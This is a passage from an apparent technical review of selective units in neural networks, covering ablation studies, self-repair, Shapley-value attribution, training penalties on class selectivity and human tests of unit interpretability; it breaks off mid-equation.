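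The prediction about selectivity is a better test of the theory because selectivity could have changed in the opposite direction. For language models, Dravid and colleagues measured whether a unit's outgoing weights were concentrated on a few words of the vocabulary or spread across many. For image models, they showed GPT-5.4 the 20 pictures that most activated each unit and asked whether one visual feature explained them all. By both measures, Rosetta neurons were more selective in larger models. The other units stayed near zero on the language measure, and GPT-5.4 classified fewer of them as having a single feature in larger image models.

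Both measures are proxies. The language measure concerns a unit's effect on the output, not what activates it, and the image measure has the usual weakness of tests that use only the top pictures. Still, GPT-5.4's judgements carry some information about what a unit responds to. Given ten new pictures, half of which activated the unit strongly, it sorted 79% of them correctly, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Some difference between Rosetta neurons and the rest is unsurprising, because matching across models favours units without a peculiar mixture of features. It is more informative that the gap widens with model size.

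### A neuron that finds JavaScript

The theory also suggests that larger models should have Rosetta neurons for rarer subjects. In larger Pythia models, more of the passages that most activated these neurons came from code and mathematics, and fewer came from general prose. All the Pythia models learned from the same text, so this shift did not happen because the larger ones had seen more code.

Dravid and colleagues tested how specialised a single neuron can be, using one from Pythia-6.9B that seemed to respond to the programming language JavaScript. They had picked it for its responses to the Pile, then tested it on CodeSearchNet, a collection of functions (short pieces of code) in six programming languages. JavaScript makes up about 6% of the collection. They averaged the neuron's activation over each function and selected the functions with the highest averages until they had as much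 text as all the JavaScript in the collection.

The selection matched the real JavaScript functions with an F1 score of 0.98. Because the two sets were the same size, precision and recall were both about 0.98. A random selection had an F1 score of 0.06. Another neuron from the same layer, which also seemed to respond to JavaScript but had no match in the other model, scored 0.09, and its top-ranked functions included some in PHP, another language used for websites.

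Dravid and colleagues then trained a version of GPT-2, which had seen little code, on each selection. They measured its perplexity on new JavaScript, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

| Training text | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| No further training | 6.73 |
| Random selection | 3.59 |
| Selection by the unmatched neuron | 3.23 |
| Selection by the Rosetta neuron | 3.02 |
| All the real JavaScript | 3.01 |

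The JavaScript neuron has far more hits than misses or false alarms, so it easily meets Gale and colleagues' standard for an object detector. But its test was in some ways easier than the one for AlexNet's monarch unit. There were only five other languages to separate from JavaScript, JavaScript was much more common than monarchs, and averaging over a whole function smooths out stray responses to single words. Dravid and colleagues chose this neuron as a case study, so its score does not show how well a typical Rosetta neuron would do. They also did not switch it off, so nobody knows whether Pythia depends on it to read or write JavaScript.

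## Does a network suffer when a selective unit is removed?

Removing one selective unit from an image classifier usually has almost no effect on overall accuracy, but it can make the network much worse at recognising a few classes. Two groups of researchers reached different conclusions about selective units in 2018, though both sets of measurements seem to be right. The first group measured overall performance and concluded that selective units are no more important than others. Later that year, the second measured the damage to individual classes and concluded that selective units matter a good deal.

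### Selectivity and overall performance

Morcos and colleagues trained a small network on the handwritten digits of MNIST, an 11-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), and a 50-layer network on ImageNet. They set one unit at a time to zero for every picture and measured how much worse the network did on pictures it had not seen in training. Then they compared this drop in performance with the unit's class selectivity index.

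In the digit network, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095, and removing many of the highly selective units had almost no effect. In the CIFAR-10 network the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective filters tended to do less damage. In the ImageNet network, removing selective filters did no more damage than removing the others. Mutual information predicted the damage no better than the selectivity index did.

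In *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, a summary for general readers, Morcos and Barrett (2018) say that "cat neurons" are no more important than "confusing" ones. They describe a cat neuron as active only for cats, but a unit with a high selectivity index can also respond to other classes, as some units in AlexNet do.

Morcos and colleagues had another reason to doubt that selectivity is useful. Batch normalization lowered selectivity and raised mutual information in their networks, and it also made CIFAR-10 networks more robust to the removal of filters in random order. Among 200 networks trained on the same images, the five that generalised best to new images were more robust to removals than the five that generalised worst.

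Morcos and colleagues warn that highly selective units may harm a network, and that studying them may mislead researchers about how networks work. They add that they measured selectivity only for classes, so the warning may not apply to units that detect features such as textures. Their removal experiments don't establish harm, because if removing a unit changes nothing, the network doesn't need that unit, but the unit isn't necessarily harmful. A better test is to train networks to be less selective and see whether they improve.

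### The bed unit

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), Zhou, Sun and colleagues measured how much accuracy each class lost when a unit was removed. One filter in the fifth layer of an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene responds mostly to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms.

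The test had 200 pictures of each kind of scene, so overall accuracy is simply the average of the 365 class accuracies.

| | Loss of accuracy within the class | Extra mistakes | Effect on overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Youth hostel | 23 points | 46 | 0.06 points |
| Bedroom | 15 points | 30 | 0.04 points |
| The other 363 classes | 0.1 points on average | 70 | 0.10 points |
| All 365 classes | 0.2 points on average | 146 | 0.20 points |

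Youth hostels and bedrooms account for about half of the extra mistakes, but they lower average accuracy by only a tenth of a point. Even if accuracy on one class fell from 100% to zero, the average across 365 classes would drop by only 0.27 points. Even a perfect grandmother cell for one kind of scene would therefore look unimportant if judged by overall accuracy.

This arithmetic explains less of what Morcos and colleagues found. The two correlations they report come from networks with only ten classes, where losing one class could lower overall accuracy by as much as ten percentage points. Removing a selective unit would still affect fewer pictures than removing a unit that serves every class, but the damage would show up much more clearly in the average accuracy.

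Like the bed filter, more than half of the filters in the same layer lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points when removed. Removing a waterfall filter lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. Some class will always be hit hardest by chance, so Zhou and colleagues also removed random directions. The worst-hit class generally lost less accuracy than when they removed single filters.

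They then removed filters one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal most reduced performance on a given class. On average, performance on that class fell by about 28% after five filters were removed and by more than 40% after ten. Removing random filters made almost no difference.

In Zhou's networks too, removing a more selective filter reduced overall accuracy less, but it reduced accuracy on the worst-affected class more. A simple classifier given only a filter's selectivity for each class correctly predicted the worst-affected class 38% of the time, compared with about 0.3% for a random guess among 365 classes.

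### Ski resorts, trees and doors

Removing a few more filters can almost eliminate a network's ability to recognise one kind of scene. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied a VGG-16 network trained on the same 365 kinds of scene. They ranked the 512 filters in its last convolutional layer by how much removing each one reduced the network's ability to tell ski resorts from other scenes. The top four detected snow, mountains, houses and trees.

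| Filters removed | Telling ski resorts from other scenes (chance: 50%) | Naming the scene (chance: 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The result was similar for the other scenes. Removing the 20 most important filters for a class reduced the network's accuracy on that class to an average of 53.0%, barely above chance. Bau and colleagues ranked the filters on training pictures and measured the drop in accuracy on different ones, so they did not just pick filters that happened to matter for the test pictures.

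None of these filters is a grandmother cell for ski resorts, and together they look more like a sparse code for scenes. Each of the 365 classes has 20 important filters, so the average filter is among the top 20 for about 14 classes. Bau and colleagues also found that the filters that best matched a recognisable concept tended to be important to more classes.

Bau and colleagues also tested an image generator trained on photographs of churches. When they switched off the 20 filters most closely associated with trees, the area covered by trees shrank by 53.3% across 10,000 images. The buildings stayed, and the generator drew the walls and windows that the trees would have hidden. Since almost half of the tree area remained, other filters must also help draw trees.

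Switching filters on could also add objects. Forcing 20 door filters to a high activation at one spot on a building usually produced a door of a suitable size and style. The same change in the sky or on a tree produced almost nothing, so the filters' effect depends on the surrounding image.

*GAN Dissection* (2018) reports that switching off 20 of 512 filters could erase most of the people, curtains or windows from generated images of conference rooms, but only made tables and chairs smaller. The paper suggests that the generator had learned that conference rooms must have chairs.

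### Which selective units matter?

The disagreement may partly come from comparing units in different layers. In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) found that units in later layers usually carried more information about the class but were also more redundant, so removing them did less damage. Informative units therefore looked unimportant when all layers were considered together. Within a single layer, the more informative and selective units usually mattered more, at least in networks with ReLU activations. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship within each group weakens or reverses when the groups are combined.

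Simpson's paradox cannot be the whole explanation, because Morcos and colleagues still found a negative relationship in early layers when they looked at each layer separately. They found none in later layers. But their convolutional networks used batch normalization, and Amjad and colleagues found no clear pattern in networks trained with it.

In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) suggest that a unit's average activity matters as well as its selectivity. They tested AlexNet on 50 ImageNet classes, and VGG-16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101 on eight. For each class, they divided the units in every layer into 16 equal groups, according to how active they were overall and how much more active they were for that class than for others. They then removed one group at a time and counted how many places the right answer fell in the network's ranking of all 1,000 classes.

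Removing highly selective units often had little effect. The largest losses came from removing the group of units that were both most selective and most active. Removing that group from one layer of AlexNet lowered the rank of "bookcase" by nearly 300 places, although "junco", a small bird, never fell by more than 60. In MobileNetV2 and ResNet101, removing some of the other groups mattered too. Hayne and colleagues think earlier studies found weak effects because they ranked units by selectivity alone, which mixes very active units with weakly active ones.

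This makes sense because setting a unit to zero changes the input to the next layer by the unit's activation multiplied by its outgoing weights. A weakly active unit can have a high selectivity index, since the index is a ratio, but removing it changes little. However, this also means that very active units may look important partly because setting them to zero disturbs the network more.

A simple classifier could identify the class from the activity of some groups of units, yet removing those groups did no harm. These units resemble the indicator lamp that Thomas and French describe. *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (2026) reports a similar result in a network that reconstructs damaged pictures. Thirty-six units responded selectively to speckle, a grainy kind of image noise, but restoring those units' normal activations did not improve the reconstruction.

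Removing selective units has done more harm in some other studies. *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that, across three models and 25 cultural groups, removing the units sensitive to one culture mainly harmed answers about that culture. In *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026), switching off 28 units of a language model lowered its performance by 17.8%. These were the units whose impact differed most between the test's text and random text. Switching off units with the highest average impact, or units chosen at random, had almost no effect.

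Removing selective units can affect accuracy on unexpected classes. In *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono (2026) removed 22 audio-model units that responded to both angry and happy speech, and accuracy fell for those two emotions. But when they removed 26 units that responded to both classical music and jazz, the change they highlight was better accuracy for country and pop.

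### What both sides can agree on

Zhou and colleagues call their results compatible with those of Morcos and colleagues, and later evidence supports that view. Both groups can agree that a large network rarely needs any one unit for its overall accuracy, and that a unit's selectivity index is a poor guide to how much removing it will reduce that accuracy. They can also agree that removing a selective unit may badly reduce accuracy on a few classes, and that the unit's selectivity gives some indication of which ones.

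Researchers can still disagree about what "important" should mean. Someone who wants to shrink a network without losing accuracy will care about the average effect of removing a unit, while someone who wants to know how the network recognises bedrooms will care about the bed unit. Removing units also doesn't show whether a network could have learned to recognise bedrooms equally well without a bed unit.

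### Why ablation can mislead

When units are redundant, removing only one can understate its importance. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, removed units one at a time and in pairs from a digit-recognition network whose first hidden layer had only 20 units. Removing some pairs did more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each unit alone. In one case, the network still recognised more than half of the sixes after losing either unit, but not after losing both.

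Amjad and colleagues found a similar problem in a layer of 500 units. They had to remove about 250 of the most informative units before the network stopped being able to classify pictures, although 100 of those units were enough for full accuracy. Removing one unit at a time from such a layer would reveal almost nothing. Removing many units in order of a score reveals more, but it should be done layer by layer. If units in early layers have lower scores, following a single ranking for the whole network can remove most of the first layer before any of the next.

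Removing a unit may also change how other units behave. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that later layers of a language model partly compensate for the loss of an earlier one, even without further training. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) traces some of this "self-repair" to units in the final layer and finds signs of several other mechanisms.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that much of this compensation is already present before the removal. Suppose one unit adds 10 to the score for the right answer, and a later unit always subtracts three-tenths of whatever the first one adds. Together they contribute 7. If we remove the first unit, the second subtracts nothing, so the score falls by 7 instead of 10. The second unit follows the same rule as before, even though the smaller drop makes it look as if it has changed to make up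 for the loss.

Ahmad and colleagues tested this in four language models that judged whether statements were true. They weakened or reversed a unit's signal by different amounts instead of deleting it. Of 81 later units and directions, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the change, and 52 of the 68 worked against the original signal.

The same experiment found selective units that matter a great deal. In each model, one or two units that distinguish sharply between true and false statements accounted for more than half of the preference for the right answer, and in Llama-3-8B it was a single unit. However, Ahmad and colleagues measured this by giving the unit the activation it would have for the opposite statement. Removing the unit would probably do less damage, because it would take away the right signal without supplying a wrong one.

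The replacement value matters in ordinary ablation too. Zero is not necessarily neutral, because if we fix the bed unit at zero when the network processes a picture of a bedroom, the next layer receives the same signal from that unit as it would for a picture with no bed. If we fix the unit at its average activation instead, the next layer receives a weak bed signal for every picture. Morcos and colleagues found that using the average did more damage than using zero, while Amjad and colleagues found a few cases in which it did slightly less.

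Removing part of a network can take away useful information and add misleading information. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call these effects "deletion" and "spoofing". To reduce spoofing, they replace the part's output with the constant that does the least damage. They tested this on attention heads and whole blocks of units in GPT-2 small, using sentences that the model had to complete with the right name. For the median part, this did only 11.1% as much damage as using zero and 33.0% as much as using the average. Most of the apparent importance therefore came from the misleading replacement values. The percentages may be different for a single filter, which they did not test.

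### Removing units in many combinations

One way to allow for redundancy is to test a unit's contribution while many different combinations of other units are missing. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, do this with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. They put the units in a random order, add them one by one to an otherwise empty network, and record how much performance changes when each unit arrives. A unit's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders:

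φᵢ = (1/*n*!) Σ [*V*(*S* with unit *i*) − *V*(*S*)]

Here *n* is the number of units, *S* is the set of units that come before unit *i* in a given order, *V* is the network's performance with only those units, and the sum runs over all *n*! orders.

Suppose a network has two units, A and B. They might be duplicates, so that either one is enough, or they might be useful only together.

| | Duplicates | Partners |
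|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with both | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy with only one | 90% | 50% |
| Accuracy with neither | 50% | 50% |
| Loss from removing A alone | 0 points | 40 points |
| Shapley value of A | 20 points | 20 points |

If A and B are duplicates, whichever comes first adds 40 points and the other adds nothing, so each averages 20. Single removals would give neither any credit. If they are partners, single removals would credit each with the full 40 points, or 80 in total for an improvement of 40. The Shapley values correctly add up to 40 in both cases, but they are 20 each either way, so they cannot show whether A and B are duplicates or partners. Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that individual contributions do not reveal such relationships, and plan to extend their method to pairs.

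An earlier version of the approach found small groups of filters that a whole network depends on. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, estimated the values of 17,216 filters in Inception-v3, an ImageNet network. Removing the top ten lowered overall accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%, while removing 20 random filters had no effect. They also looked for filters that mattered to one class but not to the whole network. Removing 20 of these lowered accuracy on carousels to 8%.

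Training also affects how much a network depends on a few units. Dixit and colleagues trained digit-recognition networks with 200 hidden units, some with a penalty on large weights. With the penalty, removing the 40 units with the highest values reduced accuracy to chance, while removing the other 160 did no harm. Without the penalty, the network still got half the digits right after losing its top 40 units.

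Testing every order is possible only for the smallest networks, so Dixit and colleagues use a random sample. They applied the method to Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 256 "experts", large sub-networks that each handle some of the text. With only 1,000 orders, the calculation took almost nine days on one processor. Each expert contains thousands of units, so repeating the calculation for every unit would take far longer.

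## Can a network do without class-selective units?

Image classifiers can do without most of the class selectivity they normally learn. When researchers penalised it during training, some networks lost a little accuracy and one gained. But a strong penalty at the very start of training does real harm. Other researchers have instead trained networks whose last filters each serve one class, and these are also accurate when there are few classes to tell apart.

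Ablation cannot show whether a network needs class-selective units, even if no duplicate units compensate for the loss. The network learned its other weights with the ablated unit in place, and a network trained without such units might have learned to do the task another way. To test this, researchers have to keep a network from learning selective units in the first place.

### A penalty on selectivity

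Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, did this by changing the loss, which is the number that training reduces:

loss = −Σ *y*(*c*) log *p*(*c*) − αμ

The first term is the usual classification loss. Here *p*(*c*) is the probability the network assigns to class *c*, and *y*(*c*) is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others, so the sum equals −log of the right class's probability. In the second term, μ is the network's mean class selectivity index. Leavitt and Morcos averaged the index over the units in each layer and then over the layers, so that later layers, which have more units, would not dominate. They left out the output layer because it has to be selective.

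The weight α sets the direction and strength of the pressure on selectivity. Training suppresses selectivity when α is negative, because selectivity then adds to the loss, and promotes it when α is positive. At α = −1, for example, lowering the mean index from 0.35 to 0.22 reduces the loss by 0.13, as much as raising the right class's probability from 50% to 57% would.

The index can be used as a training penalty because it changes smoothly with the weights, as training requires. The precision of a unit's top pictures changes in jumps, so it could not have been used as the penalty, but precision fell along with the index.

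Leavitt and Morcos trained 20 networks from different random starts for each value of α. They used CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The table's third column shows how strongly a unit with the mean index responds to the class that activates it most, compared with its average response to the other classes.

| Network and pictures | Mean index | Response to favourite class | Accuracy |
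|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 (no penalty) | 2.1 times | 51.6% |
| | 0.22 | 1.6 times | 53.6% |
| | 0.12 | 1.3 times | About the same as with no penalty |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 (no penalty) | 1.6 times | – |
| | 0.09 | 1.2 times | No loss |
| | 0.01 | 1.02 times | About 2 points lower |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 (no penalty) | 2.1 times | – |
| | 0.07 | 1.2 times | 0.5 points lower |
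| | 0.03 | 1.1 times | About 1 point lower |

ResNet-18 gained two points of accuracy when its selectivity fell by more than a third, and ResNet-20 lost only two when its selectivity fell 20-fold. At an index of 0.01, a unit's average activation carries almost no information about the class, so the network must be using combinations of units. The table also shows that selectivity is modest even without a penalty. The typical unit responds only about twice as strongly to its preferred class as to the rest, which is far less selective than a grandmother cell.

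Promoting selectivity lowered the accuracy of all three networks, even at the smallest α that Leavitt and Morcos tried. ResNet-20 lost five percentage points at α = 0.7, and ResNet-18's accuracy fell to about 25% at α = 5.

In ResNet-20, promoting selectivity left many "dead" units, which output zero for every picture and can no longer learn. These units explain little of the lost accuracy, because accuracy barely recovered when a modified ReLU that lets a weak signal through for negative sums removed all of them. Units could also have raised their selectivity index by outputting zero for nearly every picture, but at α = 0.7, most were still active for more than 80% of pictures.

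Class selectivity seems to matter least in early layers. Suppressing it in only the first three layers improved ResNet-18's accuracy and hardly affected ResNet-20's. Suppressing it in only the last three layers raised ResNet-18's accuracy by less than half a point at best and lowered ResNet-20's.

### Did the selectivity move to combinations of units?

A network could reduce the penalty by rotating its activity, as in the example of the bus and lamp units. Each unit's selectivity index would fall, but weighted sums of units would still be selective.

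Leavitt and Morcos tested for this in two ways. First, they used canonical correlation analysis, which compares the activity of two networks while ignoring rotations and other reversible linear changes. If the penalty only rotated the activity, a penalised network should be about as similar to an ordinary one as to another penalised one. But penalised networks differed more from ordinary ones than from each other at every penalty strength except the weakest tried on ResNet-18. So the penalty did more than rotate the activity, though it could still have moved some selectivity.

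The second, more direct test was to search each layer for the set of perpendicular directions with the highest selectivity index, then measure that index on new pictures. The index fell as the penalty grew stronger, so the penalty had not simply moved all the selectivity from single units to combinations of units.

Still, the best directions were always more selective than the units, and the penalty hardly changed those directions in the last two convolutional layers. This makes sense because the output layer has to calculate a separate weighted sum for each class. A network that classifies well therefore needs class-selective directions just before its output, even if it has no class-selective units there.

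### Damaged and adversarial pictures

Class selectivity might affect more than accuracy on clean photographs. In a follow-up, *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos tested networks on perturbed images.

Less selective networks were more accurate on pictures with ordinary damage such as noise or blur. ResNet-18's accuracy on damaged Tiny ImageNet pictures rose from 13.5% with no penalty on selectivity to 17% at α = −2, with gains for all 15 kinds of damage. ResNet-20's accuracy improved for 14 of 19 kinds. The benefit remained after Leavitt and Morcos allowed for differences in accuracy on clean pictures.

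Adversarial pictures gave the opposite result, with the more selective networks doing better. To make such a picture, an attacker uses the network's weights to calculate small pixel changes meant to cause a mistake. In the less selective networks, small changes to a picture altered the output more and affected units more consistently from picture to picture, which probably makes an attack easier.

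Training for robustness also changes class selectivity. Training networks to resist adversarial pictures made their units more selective, while AugMix, which trains on mixtures of altered pictures, made them less selective. A network can thus do without much of its class selectivity on clean pictures, but it may then be easier to fool deliberately.

### Selectivity in the first epoch

Networks learn many class-selective units, even if they don't need them. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, suggest that most are left over from an early stage of training when they were useful. The study followed ResNet-50 networks through 90 epochs on ImageNet, where an epoch is one pass through all the training pictures.

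Selectivity rose sharply in all four of ResNet-50's large blocks of layers during the first epoch. It then fell over the next few epochs in the first three blocks and settled at an index of about 0.2 to 0.4, but it stayed high in the last block, at about 0.7.

Removing the most selective units did more damage early in training than later, most clearly in the third block. But in the first three blocks, removing random units did even more damage at every stage of training. Removing selective units did more damage than removing random ones only in the last block.

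Ranadive and colleagues then applied the penalty to the first three blocks, at a strength of α = −20. Networks penalised from the start were clearly less accurate, and did not catch up within 60 epochs if the penalty stayed on. If it was removed after four epochs, they recovered by about epoch 20. Networks penalised only from epoch 1 or epoch 5 onwards did almost as well as ordinary ones, so the harm came from suppressing selectivity in the first epoch.

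To explain why selectivity helps early in training, Ranadive and colleagues speculate that the later layers use class signals from the earlier ones as a crude shortcut until the network learns something better. In this early period, the first and last blocks respond to pictures in similar ways, which suggests that the network is still close to a simple linear calculation.

A trained network may need little class selectivity outside its last layers, but learning seems to go better if the network can use it briefly. Ranadive and colleagues' results don't conflict with those of Leavitt and Morcos, because Leavitt and Morcos mostly used much weaker penalties on selectivity. At α = −1, Ranadive and colleagues also found little difference between applying the penalty from the start of training and delaying it.

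The penalty is also a reason for doubt, because one this strong may disrupt early learning whatever it targets. At α = −20, a mean index of 0.3 adds 6 to the loss, nearly as much as the classification term, which is about 6.9 for a network guessing among 1,000 classes. The experiment did not compare this with an equally strong penalty on something unrelated to classes.

The number of classes is also a problem. Leavitt and Morcos calculated the penalty separately for each batch of pictures, and they describe extending it to many classes as an open problem. A batch of 256 ImageNet pictures leaves out about 77% of the classes, and most of the rest appear only once. If Ranadive and colleagues calculated the penalty the same way, it would have penalized units for responding unevenly to individual pictures as well as to classes.

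### Training filters to serve one class

Other researchers want more selectivity, because a filter that responds to one class is easier to understand. In *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017) trained each filter in a network's last convolutional layers to respond to one part of one kind of animal, such as a cat's head, without labels for the parts. For a feature map of *n* by *n* positions, they defined *n*² templates, each with a single peak at a different position, and one more template for "part absent". An extra loss term trains each filter's feature map to match a peaked template on pictures of its own animal and the "absent" template on all others.

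The modification lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 3.3 percentage points in networks that only had to tell one animal from everything else. Accuracy rose by 0.5 to 8 points in networks that had to tell six or 30 animals apart, but the modified networks also had an extra convolutional layer, which may account for some of the gain.

Even these filters fail the strict test. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) concede in *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification*, a longer account of the method, that the strength of a filter's response does not separate its own category from the others well enough for classification. The method also assumes that categories do not share parts, so a dog's eyes and a cat's eyes need different filters.

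Liang, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters*, used "gates" instead. A gate is a number between 0 and 1 for each pairing of a class with a filter in the last convolutional layer. In some epochs, the network multiplies each feature map by the gate for the picture's true class and has to classify the picture from what is left. The whole loss is

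loss = error without gates + λ₁ × error with gates + λ₂ × penalty for too many open gates

where λ₁ and λ₂ are constants. Each filter must have a fully open gate for at least one class, but similar classes can share a filter. After training, the network runs without the gates, so it does not need to know the answer in advance.

During training, though, the true class determines which filters the gates leave on, so a network could learn to identify the class from which filters are off. *PICNN* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by choosing the filters according to the network's initial prediction. It divides the filters into clusters, one for each class, and trains the network to classify pictures both from all the filters and from one cluster alone.

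| Method | Pictures | Classes | Ordinary network | Class-specific filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gates | PASCAL VOC animals | 6 | 84.5% | 85.2% |
| Gates | CIFAR-10 | 10 | 91.7% | 91.9% |
| Gates | ImageNet | 1,000 | 69.8% | 67.8% |
| Clusters | CIFAR-10 | 10 | 95.2% | 95.1% |
| Clusters | CIFAR-100 | 100 | 75.5% | 72.4% |
| Clusters | Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 61.9% | 55.5% |

Exclusive clusters barely reduce accuracy with ten classes or fewer, but reduce it by two to six points with 100 or more. Sharing units between classes is probably more useful when there are many similar classes, and exclusive clusters prevent it. The results for gates may also be fragile. When Guo and colleagues ran the gate method on CIFAR-10 with a different network, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 83.0%.

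These networks depend on their class-specific filters. With Liang and colleagues' method, removing the filters for aeroplanes left the network unable to recognise aeroplanes. An ordinary network could still recognise them after losing the 10% of filters that aeroplanes activated most. In Guo and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, the cluster of filters for the predicted class alone gave 94.8% accuracy, while all the other filters together gave only 33.3%.

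The most extreme version so far is *Supervised Hebbian Class Networks* (2026), which assigns every unit in every learned layer to one class before training begins. It also trains the network without backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how each weight should change.

### Why do these methods work better than promoting the index?

None of these studies compared the two approaches directly, but one likely reason for their different results is which layers they change. Class-specific methods usually change only the last one or two convolutional layers, where units are already quite selective. Leavitt and Morcos promoted selectivity in every layer except the output, including early layers that detect edges and textures useful for all classes. The choice of layers cannot be the whole explanation, because promoting selectivity in only the last three layers also reduced accuracy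 immediately.

A better reason is that the index rewards selectivity whether or not it is useful. Gale and colleagues noted that a unit that responds to only one picture gets a perfect score. The index also does not require the units to cover all the classes, so a hundred units that all prefer cats score as well as a hundred units spread over ten classes. In Ranadive and colleagues' experiments, promoting selectivity made networks predict some classes too often in the first few epochs. Gates and clusters instead reward the network for classifying correctly from a class's own filters, so every class must have filters that help to recognise it.

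The advantage is also smaller than it looks, because most of the good results come from tests with few classes. On Tiny ImageNet, clusters lowered accuracy by 6.4 points. On the same dataset, networks that Leavitt and Morcos trained at α = 2 were about six points less accurate than those trained at α = −2. The networks and the degree of selectivity differed, but moderately promoting the selectivity index was not obviously worse than using clusters.

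### Selectivity for classes and for features

All these experiments manipulated selectivity for labelled classes, which differs from selectivity for features. Suppose a unit responds only to stripes, and stripes are equally common in half of Tiny ImageNet's 200 classes and absent from the rest. The unit's class selectivity index would be only 0.34, about average for ResNet-18 without a penalty. If stripes were equally common in every class, the index would be 0 and the penalty would not affect the unit.

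Networks that do well with little class selectivity could therefore still have many units that each represent a single feature. Penalizing class selectivity might even encourage such units if many classes share the features. On the capacity account, common features are also among the most likely to get their own units. Testing whether a network needs these units would require a measure that does not rely on class labels, such as the similarity-based score that *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity* proposes for future work.

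The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) says it is unsettled whether training should encourage or discourage monosemantic units, which respond to a single feature. It cites one result in which reducing monosemanticity improved performance, and another in which models with greater capacity were more monosemantic. Both results could be true, since larger models may be more monosemantic simply because they have more room.

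The penalised networks were also fairly small and only classified pictures. The largest, ResNet-50, has about 25 million parameters, far fewer than a large language model. Ranadive and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to networks that process language.

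## Does finding selective units help people understand a network?

Researchers may want to describe what a selective unit responds to, predict its response to new inputs, or explain and change what the network does. People can usually see what a unit's most activating inputs have in common, but they are bad at predicting its more typical responses. Descriptions written by AI models have improved a lot since 2023, at least for strong activations. Explaining what a network does with a unit requires experiments on the network, and recent experiments suggest that ordinary units are more useful for this than most researchers thought.

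### Can people tell what activates a unit?

Gale's volunteers could name a common object for very few of AlexNet's hidden units. But a unit may respond consistently to something that is hard to name, so *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) used a task that doesn't require naming. For each unit, participants saw nine images that activate it strongly and nine that activate it weakly. They had to choose which of two more images activates it more, and guessing would be right half the time.

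More than 1,900 people judged 767 randomly chosen units from nine networks. They gave over 130,000 answers, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, which was then almost ten years old and has 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, which has 89 million. Some were trained on about a million ImageNet pictures and others on 400 million pictures with captions.

When the examples were photographs, people chose correctly about 80% of the time, whichever network the unit came from. Assuming people either see the pattern or guess, this means they saw it 60% of the time and guessed correctly on half of the other 40%. Larger networks and larger training sets did not improve scores, and people did slightly worse on units from the newest designs than on units from GoogLeNet. Synthesised images helped less than photographs for every network.

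This test used the two photographs in ImageNet that activated the unit most and least, which made the task as easy as possible. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test with less extreme photographs, starting at the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Accuracy dropped sharply, and with synthesised images it fell almost to chance. But a photograph at the 99th percentile activates the unit more strongly than 99% of photographs do, so anyone who knew what the unit responds to should have recognised it. The units people understood best in the easy version were not reliably the ones they understood best in the harder one.

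Zimmermann and colleagues also checked whether units that are active for fewer pictures are easier to understand, and found no meaningful relationship. Being active for few pictures is not the same as being selective for a class, but the result is a reason not to assume that a rarely active unit has a simple explanation.

Zimmermann's study does not necessarily contradict Dravid and colleagues' finding that units shared between models become more selective as networks grow. Those units also become a smaller share of the network, so a random sample from a larger network would contain relatively few of them. In addition, Zimmermann's largest network is only about as big as the smallest that Dravid and colleagues tested.

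Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that a network's design matters more than its size for how easy its units are to interpret. In InceptionV1, another name for GoogLeNet, almost none of the units in the last layer were easy to interpret. After changing the design but not the size or the training pictures, Cammarata found that 99% to 100% of the units in that layer were. Versions spanning a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly understandable. These are one researcher's judgements in an informal essay, and GoogLeNet was among the easier networks for Zimmermann's participants, although their scores are averages over many layers, so one bad layer could easily go unnoticed.

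### Single units compared with directions

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, used a similar task to compare single units with directions (weighted sums of units). They took 80 units from ResNet-50 and 80 from VGG-16. For each unit, they collected the 300 photographs that activated it most and approximated the activity of its whole layer as

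*A* ≈ *ZD*ᵀ

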